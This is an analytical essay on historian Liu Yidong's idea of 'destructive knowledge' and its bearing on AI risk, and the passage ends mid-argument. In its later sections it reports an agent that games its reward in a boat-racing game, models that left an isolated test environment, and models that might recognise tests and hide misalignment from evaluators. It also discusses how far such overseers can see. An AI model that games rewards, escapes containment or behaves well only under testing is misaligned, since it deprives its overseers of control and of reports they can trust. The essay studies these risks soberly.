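# Liu Yidong on artificial intelligence as destructive knowledge

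## What Liu Yidong means by destructive knowledge

Liu Yidong (刘益东, born 1961) is a historian of science and research professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute for the History of Natural Sciences in Beijing. He also writes on the philosophy of technology and on science strategy. For more than two decades his main subject has been what he calls "destructive knowledge" (致毁知识), a class of scientific knowledge that, in his view, permanently adds to the danger of human ruin once somebody has produced it.

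Liu dates the term to 1999. He built on it in a 2002 paper, which the journal index Oriprobe lists in English as "On the Runaway of Scientific and Technological Knowledge Growth". The subtitle of his 2007 book, 智业革命 (roughly "The Knowledge-Industry Revolution"), presents the irreversible growth of destructive knowledge as the pressure behind a coming transformation of science, industry and society. Liu (2020), *科技重大风险与人类安全危机* ("Huge Scientific Risk and Human Security Crisis"), sets out the argument in sixteen pages of the Journal of Engineering Studies, after what he counted as 22 years of work on it. Liu (2024), *底线思维与科技审度*, an article in the journal Philosophical Analysis, applies the same concerns to the AI boom.

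### The definition

In the 2020 article, Liu uses "destructive knowledge" to mean the core principles, techniques and other core knowledge behind products or schemes that can cause ruinous disaster, such as weapons of mass destruction. His four examples are nuclear fission, the chain reaction, recombinant DNA (joining DNA from different sources) and gene editing (changing an organism's DNA at chosen points). AI is not among them, though he applies the term to it elsewhere. His test is whether the knowledge would have enormous destructive power if used in war or by someone malicious, and he says he is not sorting knowledge into good and bad.

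So the discoverer's merits don't affect whether knowledge is destructive. Liu points out that Otto Hahn was doing responsible research when he discovered fission, or he would hardly have won the Nobel Prize in chemistry for it. Fission is still destructive knowledge. Gene editing is also destructive knowledge, even though it can cure people.

The word "core" is needed to exclude knowledge such as the theory of the diesel engine, which a bomb programme also relies on for its trucks. But fission rests on earlier physics, which rests on still earlier physics, and the definition doesn't specify how much of this counts as core. It also sets no threshold for "enormous" destruction. By Liu's account, the 2007 book distinguishes narrow from broad and "hard" from "soft" destructive knowledge. The boundary matters more to him than it would to most theorists because he wants societies to stop this knowledge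 from growing, and someone would have to decide which research to stop.

Liu's term is close to the more familiar "dual-use technology", which export control applies to anything with both civilian and military uses. Many dual-use goods, such as night-vision goggles, could never ruin a civilisation. Liu's category is defined by how much harm the worst use could do, and it covers knowledge, which customs officers can't intercept at a border. The two categories overlap heavily (fission also runs power stations), but a recipe for a deadlier pathogen could count as destructive knowledge even if it had no peaceful use.

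The other term is the "double-edged sword", a standard metaphor in both Chinese and English for technology that both helps and harms. Liu thinks it can't settle a dispute, since one side can keep pointing to the benefits and the other to the harms. He also associates it with the view that technology is a neutral tool, so that safety is a matter of improving the character of its users. If the two sides ask instead how much damage a piece of knowledge could do at worst, they are at least discussing the same question.

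### The four premises

Liu's first premise is that the benefits and harms of advanced technology cannot offset each other. Nuclear power and nuclear medicine, however good, would not make up for a nuclear war, and gene therapy would not make up for a worldwide epidemic caused by a genetic weapon. The benefits and harms of ordinary technology can roughly cancel, as when the internet saves people time on searches but wastes it on games.

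This claim is hard to dispute once ruin has happened, but it is weaker than it looks when applied beforehand, because advanced technology also lowers some risks of ruin. For example, the methods that might help someone build a pathogen also help others develop a vaccine against it. In such cases, the benefit and the harm are both changes in the chance of catastrophe, so they can at least partly offset each other. This leaves a narrower premise, that no amount of ordinary benefits compensates for ruin.

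His second premise is that knowledge cannot be unmade. Governments can dismantle nuclear weapons but not the knowledge of how to make them, and a laboratory can lock up a virus but not the knowledge of how to make or copy it. Liu remarks that making a discovery once is the same as making it a hundred times. Practical skill does fade. A country that had built no warheads for two generations would have forgotten a good deal, and its engineers would need years to relearn it. That delay would be worth having, but the principles would still be available to them.

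Liu next argues that knowledge, once it exists, tends to be applied, which he calls the chain effect. Research and development institutionalizes this chain. He thinks the tendency is strongest for the most destructive knowledge, because a country that falls behind expects to be beaten. Einstein urged the United States to build an atomic bomb because he feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. Liu uses the chain effect to challenge people who accept forbidden zones in technology but not in science. If scientific findings lead to applications, he argues, anyone who accepts limits on applications must also accept limits on science.

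This is the loosest of the four. "Application" covers both building a weapon and using it, and the first doesn't always lead to the second. The United States bombed Hiroshima less than seven years after the discovery of fission, but no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Liu attributes that to luck, citing crises and accidents that nearly ended differently. He may be right, but ruin comes from using weapons, and a tendency to use them is much harder to establish than a tendency to build them.

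The fourth premise is that research drives its own growth without end. Curiosity, the race to make discoveries first, competition and capital all encourage more research, and science creates needs as well as meeting them. Liu quotes Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, as saying that scientists find the deep things in science because it is possible to find them, whether or not they are useful.

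A 2015 magazine piece by Liu, *成也科技败也科技* ("Made by technology, undone by technology"), gives the economic version of the argument. He observes that a computer chip can last seven or eight years, but a chip maker that waited for its products to wear out would go bankrupt. So Intel kept releasing new processors and Microsoft new versions of Windows, and an economy that depends on such firms for jobs cannot let them stop. Liu calls the result "extensive innovation" (粗放式创新), which counts the economic return and gives little or no weight to the dangers that fall on others. He compares it to a village paper mill that gets rich by polluting the river, and says the United States is that kind of enterprise, with the whole world downstream.

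All this makes it plausible that knowledge in general will keep growing. But destructive knowledge is a small part of the total, and a faster processor does not obviously add to it. The premise supports Liu's argument only if new research keeps discovering destructive principles at some steady rate, which Liu does not estimate.

### From accumulation to certainty

Together, the premises imply that the stock of dangerous knowledge can grow but never shrink. Liu also argues that, under the model of development now dominant in rich countries, societies cannot selectively increase useful knowledge while holding back the destructive kind. He concludes that the danger accumulates. Unless people stop the process in time, a ruinous disaster becomes increasingly probable and, past a certain level of danger, must happen. Liu is predicting what happens if the present model continues and people do not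 intervene.

He says that 26 reasons support the step about selectivity. The 2020 article gives the number without the list and refers the reader to the second part of the 2002 paper. It does give six reasons of its own why a society cannot keep the benefits of technology and avoid the harms, without saying whether they come from the 26:

- People judge harm from different standpoints, and from a military one an atomic bomb is no harm at all.
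- Some harms surface late, as with the insecticide DDT.
- Firms leave known harms in place when removing them costs money.
- Once a finding is out, somebody will try every use it has, and nobody can split the good uses from the bad.
- Competition pushes people into technologies that they would rather leave alone.
- Great destructive power is a temptation, since it gives its holder a say over who lives and dies.

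Liu also credits the 2002 paper with identifying a dilemma about forbidding research. Early on, when a ban could still work, nobody can tell which research to ban. By the time they can, related discoveries have made the ban useless. A narrow ban is easy to impose but does little, and an effective one would have to be too broad to impose.

These are good reasons to expect trouble, and the dilemma about bans is the best of them, but none includes an estimate of how often disaster would occur. Some apply just as well to ordinary pollution as to ruin, and societies do sometimes correct pollution. Many countries, for example, ended the farm use of DDT once its effects were plain. Liu can correctly answer that ruin allows no second attempt, but the severity of a disaster doesn't support his conclusion about its likelihood.

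A little arithmetic shows what certainty would take. The calculation is an illustration and not Liu's own. Let p_t be the chance of ruin in year t, given that humanity has got that far. The chance of surviving a run of years is the product of the chances of surviving each one, so the chance of ruin at some point in the run is

P = 1 − Π(1 − p_t)

where Π means "multiply together for every year t". Everything then depends on how the yearly risk moves.

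| Yearly risk (illustration, not Liu's figures) | Chance of ruin within a century | Chance of ruin eventually |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at 1% and grows by 1% of itself each year | about 82% | 100% |
| Stays at 1% | about 63% | 100% |
| Starts at 1% and falls slowly, to 0.5% after a century (p_t = 1/(100 + t), counting from t = 0) | about 50% | 100% |
| Starts at 1% and falls by 5% of itself each year | about 18% | about 18% |

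Unless ruin is certain in some single year, it is certain in the long run only if the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit. In the last row, the risks add up to just 0.2, so the total chance of ruin levels off at about 18%.

Irreversibility means that the stock of knowledge never shrinks, but it does not settle which row the world is in, because the yearly risk also depends on who can use the knowledge, who wants to, and what stands in their way. In an example from Liu's 2015 article, anyone can download the genetic sequence of smallpox or of the 1918 influenza virus. For an ordinary person it is only a string of letters, but better DNA synthesisers could turn it into a virus, which would raise the risk without any change in the knowledge. Vaccines, or synthesis companies that check their orders, could also make the sequence less dangerous each year, even though it stays online for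 good.

Liu Xiaoting, a philosopher at Beijing Normal University, draws a more modest lesson from the same work in *风险本质与发展转型* ("The Nature of Risks and the Transformation of Development", 2020). He also wants to replace the "double-edged sword" model of risk with a "ruin" model, but he credits Liu Yidong with showing that nobody can eliminate major technological risk, because destructive knowledge grows irreversibly. The premises do support this weaker claim, but a risk that nobody can eliminate may still stay small, or shrink fast enough for humanity to have a good chance of outlasting it.

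The third row of the table, however, supports Liu Yidong. In that case the defences improve every year, forever, and ruin still comes, so progress refutes him only if it is fast. His claim of certainty depends on his view that the defences have many gaps at least as much as it depends on irreversibility.

Liu's direct evidence that the danger is rising is thin. He cites a Chinese dissertation that counted about 6,152 technological disasters between 1900 and 2006, 92% of them in roughly the last thirty years, and a US government report of 16 leaks from American biological laboratories in 2004 and 269 in 2010. Better record-keeping probably explains part of both increases. The larger problem is that such tallies consist overwhelmingly of ordinary accidents, which Liu insists differ in kind from major technological risks, so they can't be used to estimate the yearly chance of human ruin.

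### His complaint about Bostrom and Baum

Liu believes that Western research on extreme risks has missed most of this. He mainly criticizes Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who then directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risk. He praises Bostrom's work on concepts and classification, but objects that Western researchers describe the dangers without asking why the safeguards against them fail or questioning the economic system that produces the dangers. He also dislikes that they treat asteroids and engineered viruses as one subject.

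Liu is right to want asteroid strikes treated separately. Their probability does not rise as astronomers publish more papers, so an argument about accumulating knowledge does not apply to them. He also has a case against the document he singles out, a 2017 report on diplomacy and governance that he attributes to Bostrom's team. As Liu summarises it, the report names pandemics, extreme climate change and nuclear war as the most urgent risks and recommends more cooperation, better governance and more concern for the future. Those recommendations are of little use to someone who thinks cooperation keeps failing.

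The complaint is unfair to Bostrom's work as a whole. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) classified the risks of true information spreading and causing harm or enabling someone to cause it, which covers most of what Liu calls destructive knowledge. Liu's omission of *弱势世界假设* (Bostrom, 2018), the Chinese translation of *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is harder to excuse. There Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. He argues that a world with weak preventive policing and weak global governance would probably not survive drawing a black ball, which stands for a civilization-destroying invention. He is explaining why safeguards fail, and he starts from a premise very like Liu's second. Liu did use the term first, by his own dating, and he blames market competition far more than Bostrom does.

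Liu and Baum disagree less than Liu suggests. Liu dismisses as a platitude the statement that global catastrophes are improbable but terrible, and says his own findings are the complete opposite. He attributes the statement to Baum and a colleague, Grant Wilson, but the article he cites is by Wilson alone. A risk can be low in any one year and still be high over the long run, as the second row of the table shows. In 2015 Liu quoted, as a warning, Bostrom's estimate of at least a 20% chance of human extinction this century. Spread evenly, 20% over a century is about 0.2% a year, which most people would call improbable. Liu also quotes Baum and another colleague, Anthony Barrett, as saying that researchers have made no major breakthrough in reducing such risks, so they had at least noticed that the solutions were missing.

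## How artificial intelligence fits the argument

Liu brings up AI several times in the 2020 article, though not among the four examples he gives with his definition of destructive knowledge. He groups strong AI, which usually means AI as generally capable as a person, with synthetic biology and gene editing as research that should require a licence. He also discusses AI weapons, and he names bad people, extremists and robots as those who might use advanced technology to give orders and do evil.

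Wang Yanyu (2020), in *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on the Risks of Artificial Intelligence"), attributes three more claims to Liu. Wang works at Liu's institute, and the same project funded their articles, which appeared in the same journal issue, so he is well informed about Liu's work but also sympathetic to it. By Wang's account, Liu argued in 2002 that AI can threaten human safety before it surpasses human intelligence overall, and that AI can produce destructive knowledge. In 2019 Liu added that AI's strategic skill, or ability to outplay an opponent, can exceed ours and serve evil ends. Wang states each claim briefly and omits Liu's reasons, so any reasoning behind them has to be reconstructed.

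AI has three roles across these passages. People could use knowledge about AI to make weapons, as they used knowledge about fission. AI could discover further destructive knowledge. Or an AI system could do the harm itself. Liu doesn't separate these roles in the 2020 article, but they need different evidence, and a reader could accept one and reject another.

### AI as destructive knowledge

Liu discusses AI weapons while criticizing the theory that countries are safe as long as each can destroy the other. He thinks people wrongly drew this theory from the nuclear standoff and then extended it to genetic weapons, nanoweapons and AI weapons. Unlike nuclear weapons, these newer weapons don't depend on scarce materials, and they are easier to use, so they can spread to people whom no government controls. Hackers, company laboratories and terrorists can all use research tools that are open to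 the whole world. A threat of retaliation does little to deter an attacker whom nobody can identify or who has no country to lose.

In 2015 Liu credited the point about materials to Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. Joy had argued in a 2000 essay that gene technology, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear, biological and chemical weapons because people could use them for mass destruction without rare materials. Joy was at least as worried that the new technologies could copy themselves, but Liu leaves this out. For AI, copying may matter more than materials, since anyone who has a piece of software can copy it perfectly for almost nothing.

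It is less clear that AI weapons could ruin a civilisation. Wang describes a film that the computer scientist Stuart Russell showed at a United Nations weapons meeting in Geneva in 2017, in which tiny drones identify students by their faces and kill them within moments. Wang adds that the technology in the film already existed. Such drones would be horrible weapons, but an attacker would need enormous numbers of them to threaten humanity. Making that many would take factories, which are easier to find than recipes, whereas an engineered virus needs no factory after the first batch.

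It is also unclear which knowledge is the "core" here. The learning methods inside a targeting system are much the same as those inside translation software. If the methods count, then most of the field is destructive knowledge. If only the targeting software counts, the core is more like the blueprint of one weapon than like fission. Liu includes gene editing, a general technique with medical uses, which suggests the wider reading. But gene editing qualifies because someone could use it to make a pathogen. To put machine learning in the same class, Liu has to name the ruinous thing it would make or do, and drones are a weak example. Stronger examples would involve what AI systems might discover, or what they might do on their own.

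### AI as a producer of destructive knowledge

The claim that AI can produce destructive knowledge adds the most to Liu's general argument, which depends on research continuing to uncover destructive principles. As far as anyone knows, AI doesn't change the share of discoveries that are destructive, but it could greatly increase the total number of discoveries. Training a biologist takes about a decade, but a company that has trained one capable model can run thousands of copies of it the same week.

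This also explains why Liu claims that AI can threaten humanity before it surpasses human intelligence overall. A system that excelled only at virology would be enough. Predicting when AI will become smarter than people is therefore the wrong way to predict when it will become dangerous, and Liu deserves some credit for seeing this in 2002. Wang points out that AI before 2010 mostly followed fixed rules and couldn't learn, which made the debate at that time largely guesswork.

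Wang's own evidence, from 2020, is modest. He mentions an AI method, presented at a US Department of Energy meeting in 2018, that researchers had used to find nearly 6,000 previously unknown viruses. He also mentions programs that learn from known chemical reactions and then propose new substances. Finding a virus is far from knowing how to make it more dangerous, and public health workers have good reasons to want such a list.

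A harder test of the claim is a hypothetical case in which two rival AI companies, while trying out new models, each find a mathematical weakness in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies announce the discovery but withhold their methods.

Liu doesn't give this example, but it would plainly fit the role of AI as a producer. A mathematical weakness in encryption is also "core" knowledge in his sense, because it is the principle behind an attack and not just a tool for one. It is doubtful whether the harm would be great enough. Broken encryption could allow theft, spying and forged identities on a huge scale, and perhaps attacks on power or water systems, although those require more than reading messages. A society could recover from most of this, so the knowledge would be dangerous but probably not ruinous, unless Liu's broader or "soft" categories include it.

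Such a weakness would also differ from fission in a way that Liu's premises don't allow for. People can replace a cipher, and once they have done so everywhere, the knowledge of how to break it will still exist, as he says it must, but it will be nearly harmless except to old messages that somebody saved. Nobody can replace cities with something that a chain reaction won't destroy. So permanent knowledge can create temporary danger, and whether a discovery adds to an accumulating danger depends on whether its targets can change. Such changes take years, though, and the risk is real in the meantime.

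If companies withheld the methods, that would mostly not count against Liu's claim that societies cannot produce knowledge selectively, because the models would already have produced them. The companies would be selecting only what to publish. It is hard to see how a company could train a model to be excellent at all mathematics except the mathematics that breaks ciphers.

Liu's position on the spread of destructive knowledge is weaker. He asks how a society could stop both the growth and the spread of such knowledge, and he stresses that the race to be first drives science. That race would tempt both companies to publish, and an imagined case can't show that they would resist. But if they did, defenders would have time to change their systems while only two companies knew the methods, so Liu's remark that making a discovery once is the same as making it a hundred times would be too strong.

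The secret might not last long. If two companies could discover it separately, a third probably could too, and everyone else would learn from the announcement that there was something to find. Withholding it would only delay others. That delay may give people enough time to repair a weakness, but it would help much less if the secret were a recipe for a pathogen with no vaccine.

### Losing control of knowledge and losing control of AI

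The title of Liu's 2002 paper describes the growth of knowledge as 失控, out of control. He means that society cannot stop dangerous knowledge from growing and spreading. Wang uses the same word for AI systems that, without effective supervision, drift from their original aims and behave in ways nobody intended. English speakers who worry about "loss of control" to AI nearly always mean something like Wang's sense, so they could easily mistake Liu for someone who shared their worry early on.

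But most of his argument does not depend on AI having goals of its own. Suppose that every AI system did exactly what its user asked. If one user asked for a way to make a virus more contagious, the system would provide it, and society would lose control of that knowledge even though every system remained under perfect control. Obedience even makes this worse, since an obedient system would help people who intend harm as readily as anyone else. Fully solving the problem of getting AI to follow instructions would therefore not resolve Liu's main worry.

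To get from there to people losing control of an AI system, and to ruin as a result, several more things have to be true:

1. The system pursues an aim over many steps and can act on the world, instead of only answering questions.
2. Its aim differs from what people want.
3. People don't notice, or can't correct or stop it in time.
4. It is capable enough for the outcome to be ruinous.

Liu's argument is useful on capability and detection. If AI can outplay people strategically, it may well get past their precautions. The 2020 article contains a related principle, that people cannot see through a trap set by those of greater ability, much as drug testers in sport struggle to catch the better chemists. Liu is writing about people, but the principle applies naturally to a machine that is a better strategist than its overseers.

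Liu says much less about why a machine's aims would differ from ours. His magic-ring dilemma, in which advanced technology lets weaker and weaker actors do enormous wrong, assumes that if enough people have that power, somebody will be tempted to use it. He includes robots among these actors without explaining what would tempt a robot. A person might want money, revenge or power over others, but a robot lacks the human history behind those motives, so the explanation has to come from how people build and train it.

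Wang tries to supply one by dividing strong AI into two types. The first would become conscious at some point and set out to control humanity. Wang considers this unrealistic, more a philosopher's idea than a scientific one, and cites the neuroscientist Poo Mu-ming on how little brain scientists know about how consciousness arises. The second would adjust its goals or form new ones, and then act on them. Wang thinks this type is highly likely to appear, given enough time, because AI researchers keep trying to make their systems more autonomous and better at improving themselves.

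Wang is right to drop consciousness, but there is a better reason than his: a system with no inner life could still pursue an aim that is bad for people and resist attempts to stop it. Wang relies on our ignorance about consciousness, which doesn't show that nobody will produce it, since engineers have often built things before anyone could explain them. By tying awakening to domination, he also makes domination look more fanciful than it is.

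Liu's evidence that AI can form its own goals is also weaker than his confidence suggests. He describes seven ways this could happen and illustrates them with cases such as Google's AutoML, a 2017 system for designing other AI systems, and Promobot IR77, a robot that twice tried to leave its laboratory within a week in 2016. Neither case shows a machine adopting a new goal. AutoML did design new networks, but Google's engineers had told it what to optimise. The robot may have had a faulty navigation system, or the incidents may have been a publicity stunt.

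The most useful example comes from another part of Wang's article, where he lists AI systems that have already gone out of control. Researchers at OpenAI trained an AI player on a boat-racing video game. The player went round in circles, catching fire and hitting other boats, because it scored more that way than by finishing the race. It was still pursuing its original goal, a high score, but that goal was a poor stand-in for what the researchers wanted. Wang therefore assumes more than he needs to, because a machine with a fixed goal can come into conflict with people if they specify the goal badly, which they often do.

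The same holds for language models. *人工智能安全风险凸显* ("AI Safety Risks Come to the Fore"), a China News Service article by Zhao Jiahong, Liu Yuan and Kong Renyuan (2026), quotes Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at Renmin University of China. Zeng sees such models as a mirror of human society, whose behaviour reflects the statistics of their training text rather than values they have formed. This doesn't reassure him. His team has catalogued 176 patterns of bad human behaviour and found fewer than 30 of them in current models, which he takes to mean that many risks haven't surfaced yet. It could also mean that the models never learned the other patterns, or that their developers trained them out.

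Zhao and colleagues also report that OpenAI acknowledged in July 2026 that its models had left an isolated test environment during an internal evaluation. This is better evidence for AI as a wrongdoer than anything in Wang's list, because a leading developer had deliberately put up the barrier that the models crossed. The incident is mostly relevant to whether people can contain a system. It does not establish that the models had aims of their own, and nothing ruinous followed. Still, Liu's decision to put robots next to extremists may have seemed fanciful in 2020, and readers have less reason to think so now.

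### How much depends on the nuclear comparison

Liu's favourite example is fission, so a critic could object that AI isn't much like nuclear technology. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), two international relations scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, make that case at length in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting Past the Nuclear Analogy Trap"). They don't mention Liu. They criticise Yoshua Bengio, the AI pioneer who wants limits on the release of advanced AI; Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who looked to nuclear arms control for ways to prevent an AI arms race; and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general who in 2023 called for an AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

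Su and Jia start from how the technologies spread. Nuclear technology came out of secret laboratories and has a limited set of uses, whereas AI depends heavily on open-source work and gets much of its value from uses that nobody can list in advance. Su and Jia therefore find AI closer to solar power. They argue that a nuclear regulator knows what the danger is but may not know who has the material, while an AI regulator is as ignorant as everyone else of what the risks are and where they will appear. Controls built around uranium, plutonium and a few large facilities therefore fit AI badly, and could slow useful innovation and widen the gap between countries with and without AI.

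They also argue that the comparison appeals to people because nuclear technology and AI both stand out from the other technologies of their day. But this shared feature is little evidence that the two work alike. They think the analogy also evokes the Cold War, making the United States and China look like two sealed blocs in a zero-sum contest, even though their economies are closely linked and many other countries matter.

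Much of this doesn't affect Liu's argument, because he classes technologies by the harm of their worst use, not by whether they are revolutionary. He himself insists on the main difference that Su and Jia find, that AI spreads more easily. They conclude that nuclear-style controls won't work well for AI, which is compatible with his conclusion that AI weapons are harder to contain than nuclear ones.

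The nuclear case is rather awkward for Liu. The principles of the bomb have been public for decades, yet only nine countries have one, in large part because the materials are hard to make and possible to monitor. Controlling the materials has done much to limit the bomb's spread, which controlling the knowledge could not do. If AI has no equivalent bottleneck, the permanence of knowledge matters more for AI than it did for fission, and this difference strengthens Liu's argument.

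AI has a bottleneck at the training stage, because training a leading model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which very few companies can make. Su and Jia note that computing power became a bottleneck only with the rise of large language models. They doubt that export controls can exploit it, and they cite the open models of the Chinese company DeepSeek as a sign that a blockade won't work. Running a copy of a finished model takes far fewer chips. Liu's claim about scarce materials therefore holds for a small drone but not for training a leading model, though it becomes roughly true once somebody releases or steals the model.

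The objection does weaken his argument about severity. His test is how much damage a piece of knowledge could do at worst, and for fission the answer is well understood. If Su and Jia are right that nobody can say in advance what the risks of AI are, the test has no answer yet for AI in general, and he can't infer one from Hiroshima. He would probably reply that not knowing the worst case is a reason for caution. That is fair, but he still needs to say what to be cautious about. For particular discoveries, such as a deadlier pathogen, he can describe the disaster and how it would come about. For AI as a whole, he would need to explain how people would lose control of the machines, which is the least developed part of his texts.

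Liu's remedy does draw on the nuclear model. He proposes licences and a single worldwide law, which resemble the centralised control that Su and Jia consider unsuitable for AI. If the new weapons spread as easily as he says, that control would be harder to enforce.

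## Why he expects ethics, law and oversight to fail

Liu says humanity faces an unprecedented "dual challenge": the risks from advanced technology are growing, and the defences against them have serious gaps. His prediction of certain ruin depends heavily on these gaps. In the 2020 article he lists ten of them, and concedes that some overlap and that the list is incomplete.

Four of the ten repeat points from the rest of his argument: societies cannot take the benefits of technology without the harms, they cannot choose which knowledge to produce, the Western model of development rewards haste, and scholars have studied the problem too little. The other six have more to do with AI.

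### Rules that don't reach every laboratory

The first gap Liu identifies is that ethics and law cannot bind every laboratory and expert in the world. An ordinary rule can work even though some people break it, because each offender does limited harm, but in the most dangerous research one offender may be enough to make the rule fail. Liu counts 233 countries and regions with different rules, and adds that the high seas and desert islands are even harder to monitor. His example is a baby born in 2016 with DNA from three people. The United States bans the technique, so an American team used it in Mexico.

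That case shows how easily researchers can avoid a national ban, but the birth endangered nobody else, so it isn't evidence that one breach can be ruinous.

Wang offers two AI cases from before 2020. Google set up an AI ethics board in 2014, but in 2018 the press revealed that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. More than 4,000 employees signed a protest letter, and Google decided to leave the project after 2019. Wang doubted that Google's restraint would last, and noted that Amazon and Microsoft were keen to sell to the Pentagon. The doubt was justified, because in February 2025 Google dropped the pledge against weapons work that it had made in its AI principles of June 2018. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, announcing the change, wrote of a global competition for leadership in AI.

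Wang's other case is autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. In July 2018, about 2,400 researchers from more than 90 countries signed a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. Two months later, at UN talks in Geneva, Russia, the United States, South Korea, Israel and Australia opposed formal negotiations on fully autonomous weapons. In a 2019 report, government experts asked only that such weapons comply with international humanitarian law.

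The talks have moved slowly since then. On 21 November 2026 governments in Geneva agreed to develop rules within two years, but left open whether these would be binding. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention under which they met has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." Activists say armed drones that strike targets independently are already used in a few conflicts.

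Both cases support Liu, though Google's shows only that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise. The consensus rule largely explains the outcome in Geneva. According to Farge, some observers and former military officials want states to consider a process outside the UN framework. Governments negotiated the landmine treaty this way in 1997. The United States and Russia never joined it, but the trade in mines still nearly stopped. The treaty has since lost members, because several European countries that feared Russia decided in 2025 to leave.

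A safeguard can lower risk without binding everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 laboratories each have an independent 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. Rules that eliminated the risk at 900 of them and had no effect on the other 100 would reduce that chance to under 10%.

Liu has a good reply based on his premises. At just under 10% a year, the chance of disaster reaches 63% again after ten years, so the rules only delay that level of risk by nine years. The knowledge doesn't disappear in that time, and more laboratories may acquire it. The laboratories that escape the rules are also likely to be the most reckless, so binding 90% of laboratories probably removes less than 90% of the risk. But nothing in his premises implies that people will waste the nine years. They could use the time to extend the rules or build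 defences that work against everyone.

### Responsible researchers and deterred states

Liu thinks that making scientists more responsible, a common response to weak rules, would fail even if it worked on nearly all of them, because a few exceptions can do the damage. Responsible people can also produce ruinous knowledge, as Hahn did. People also disagree about what responsibility requires. Americans who feared a German bomb saw the Manhattan Project as responsible innovation, but Liu considers nuclear weapons research the least responsible innovation of all from humanity's point of view. He faults "responsible research and innovation", a European policy movement, for never asking which research was the most dangerous.

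AI developers can reason much as the Americans did. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-minded developers at the front. That may be true of Anthropic, but if every developer believes the same about itself, they will all speed up and feel justified in doing so.

Individual scruples don't slow a field much either. Wang mentions Joseph Redmon, the creator of YOLO, a widely used program for recognising objects in images. Redmon gave up computer vision research in 2020 because of its military uses and its threat to privacy. Other researchers released the next version of YOLO about two months later.

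Liu's third gap is mutual deterrence, which he thinks fails once weapons spread beyond states. For AI, the best evidence now comes from cyberattacks. In April 2026, prominent AI scientists including Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell met in London and signed a joint statement. They warned that on current trends, non-state actors with limited technical skill could have some state-level cyberattack methods within a year (Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, 2026).

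This is a forecast by people who want governments to act, but if it is even roughly right, threats of retaliation between states will not deter many of the attackers. But states have never relied on deterrence alone against criminals. They also repair software, keep backups and make arrests. Deterrence may still restrain the states themselves, which have the most destructive weapons. Liu has shown that deterrence is not enough, but not that it fails.

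### Detecting what more able parties hide

Liu argues that people cannot see through those of greater ability. He treats this as a law and applies it to accidental risks as well as deliberate traps. He adds that preventing a risk is harder than creating one, because prevention takes agreement, while anyone can create a risk alone.

Liu's comparison with doping in sport is less bleak than he suggests, because testers can later catch athletes they first missed. They freeze samples and retest them years later with better methods, and have caught more than a hundred competitors from the 2008 and 2012 Olympics this way. Liu could fairly answer that catching someone years later lets officials take back a medal but would not undo a pandemic.

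For AI, the law would apply most directly to a company testing a model that may be clever enough to fool its tests. In October 2025 Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned models (ones whose aims differ from what their developers want) would contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still considered severe hidden misalignment very unlikely, but its limitations include the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities, and recognise tests more often, than the company believes. A model that recognises tests could behave well only during them.

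METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was light and based only on the internal version of the report.

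This uncomfortable evidence favours Liu. If the main reason for reassurance is that the models can't do much harm, that reason will weaken as models improve.

Even so, three outsiders who had seen far less than Anthropic's own staff could tell that the company's case was inadequate, without having to find a hidden danger. An overseer who can't tell whether a system is dangerous can still tell that nobody has shown it to be safe, and can refuse permission on that ground. Liu's law doesn't account for this option. METR, however, has no power to refuse permission, and under the terms of this review Anthropic could even have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

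Some of the overseers' disadvantage also comes from limited access rather than limited ability. METR's evaluators saw a great deal of internal evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what they found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The company had announced in October that six METR staff would get access much like that of employees, and that it could not veto their reports.

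A month earlier, SE Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that the company could revoke any authority METR had. The new terms address little of this. A government could require access and independence by law, but it couldn't make an evaluator cleverer than the model that way.

### Too early or too late to forbid

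David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so established that changing it is slow and expensive.

Liang Zheng, who studies AI governance at Tsinghua University, told the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao (2023) that people have repeatedly resolved this dilemma. Carmakers fitted brakes before cars reached the mass market, and were still adding safety features such as airbags more than a century after the car's invention. Liang admitted that AI is moving much faster.

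Cars also killed a great many people while their makers learned, and Liu's concern is with errors that allow no second attempt.

Liu extends the dilemma in two ways. First, he proposes his own dilemma about research bans, based on what he calls the short-bridge principle, which holds that people can reach new knowledge only from existing knowledge close to it. Nobody can recognise a dangerous line of research until the neighbouring results exist, and by then everyone who has those results is close to the dangerous knowledge.

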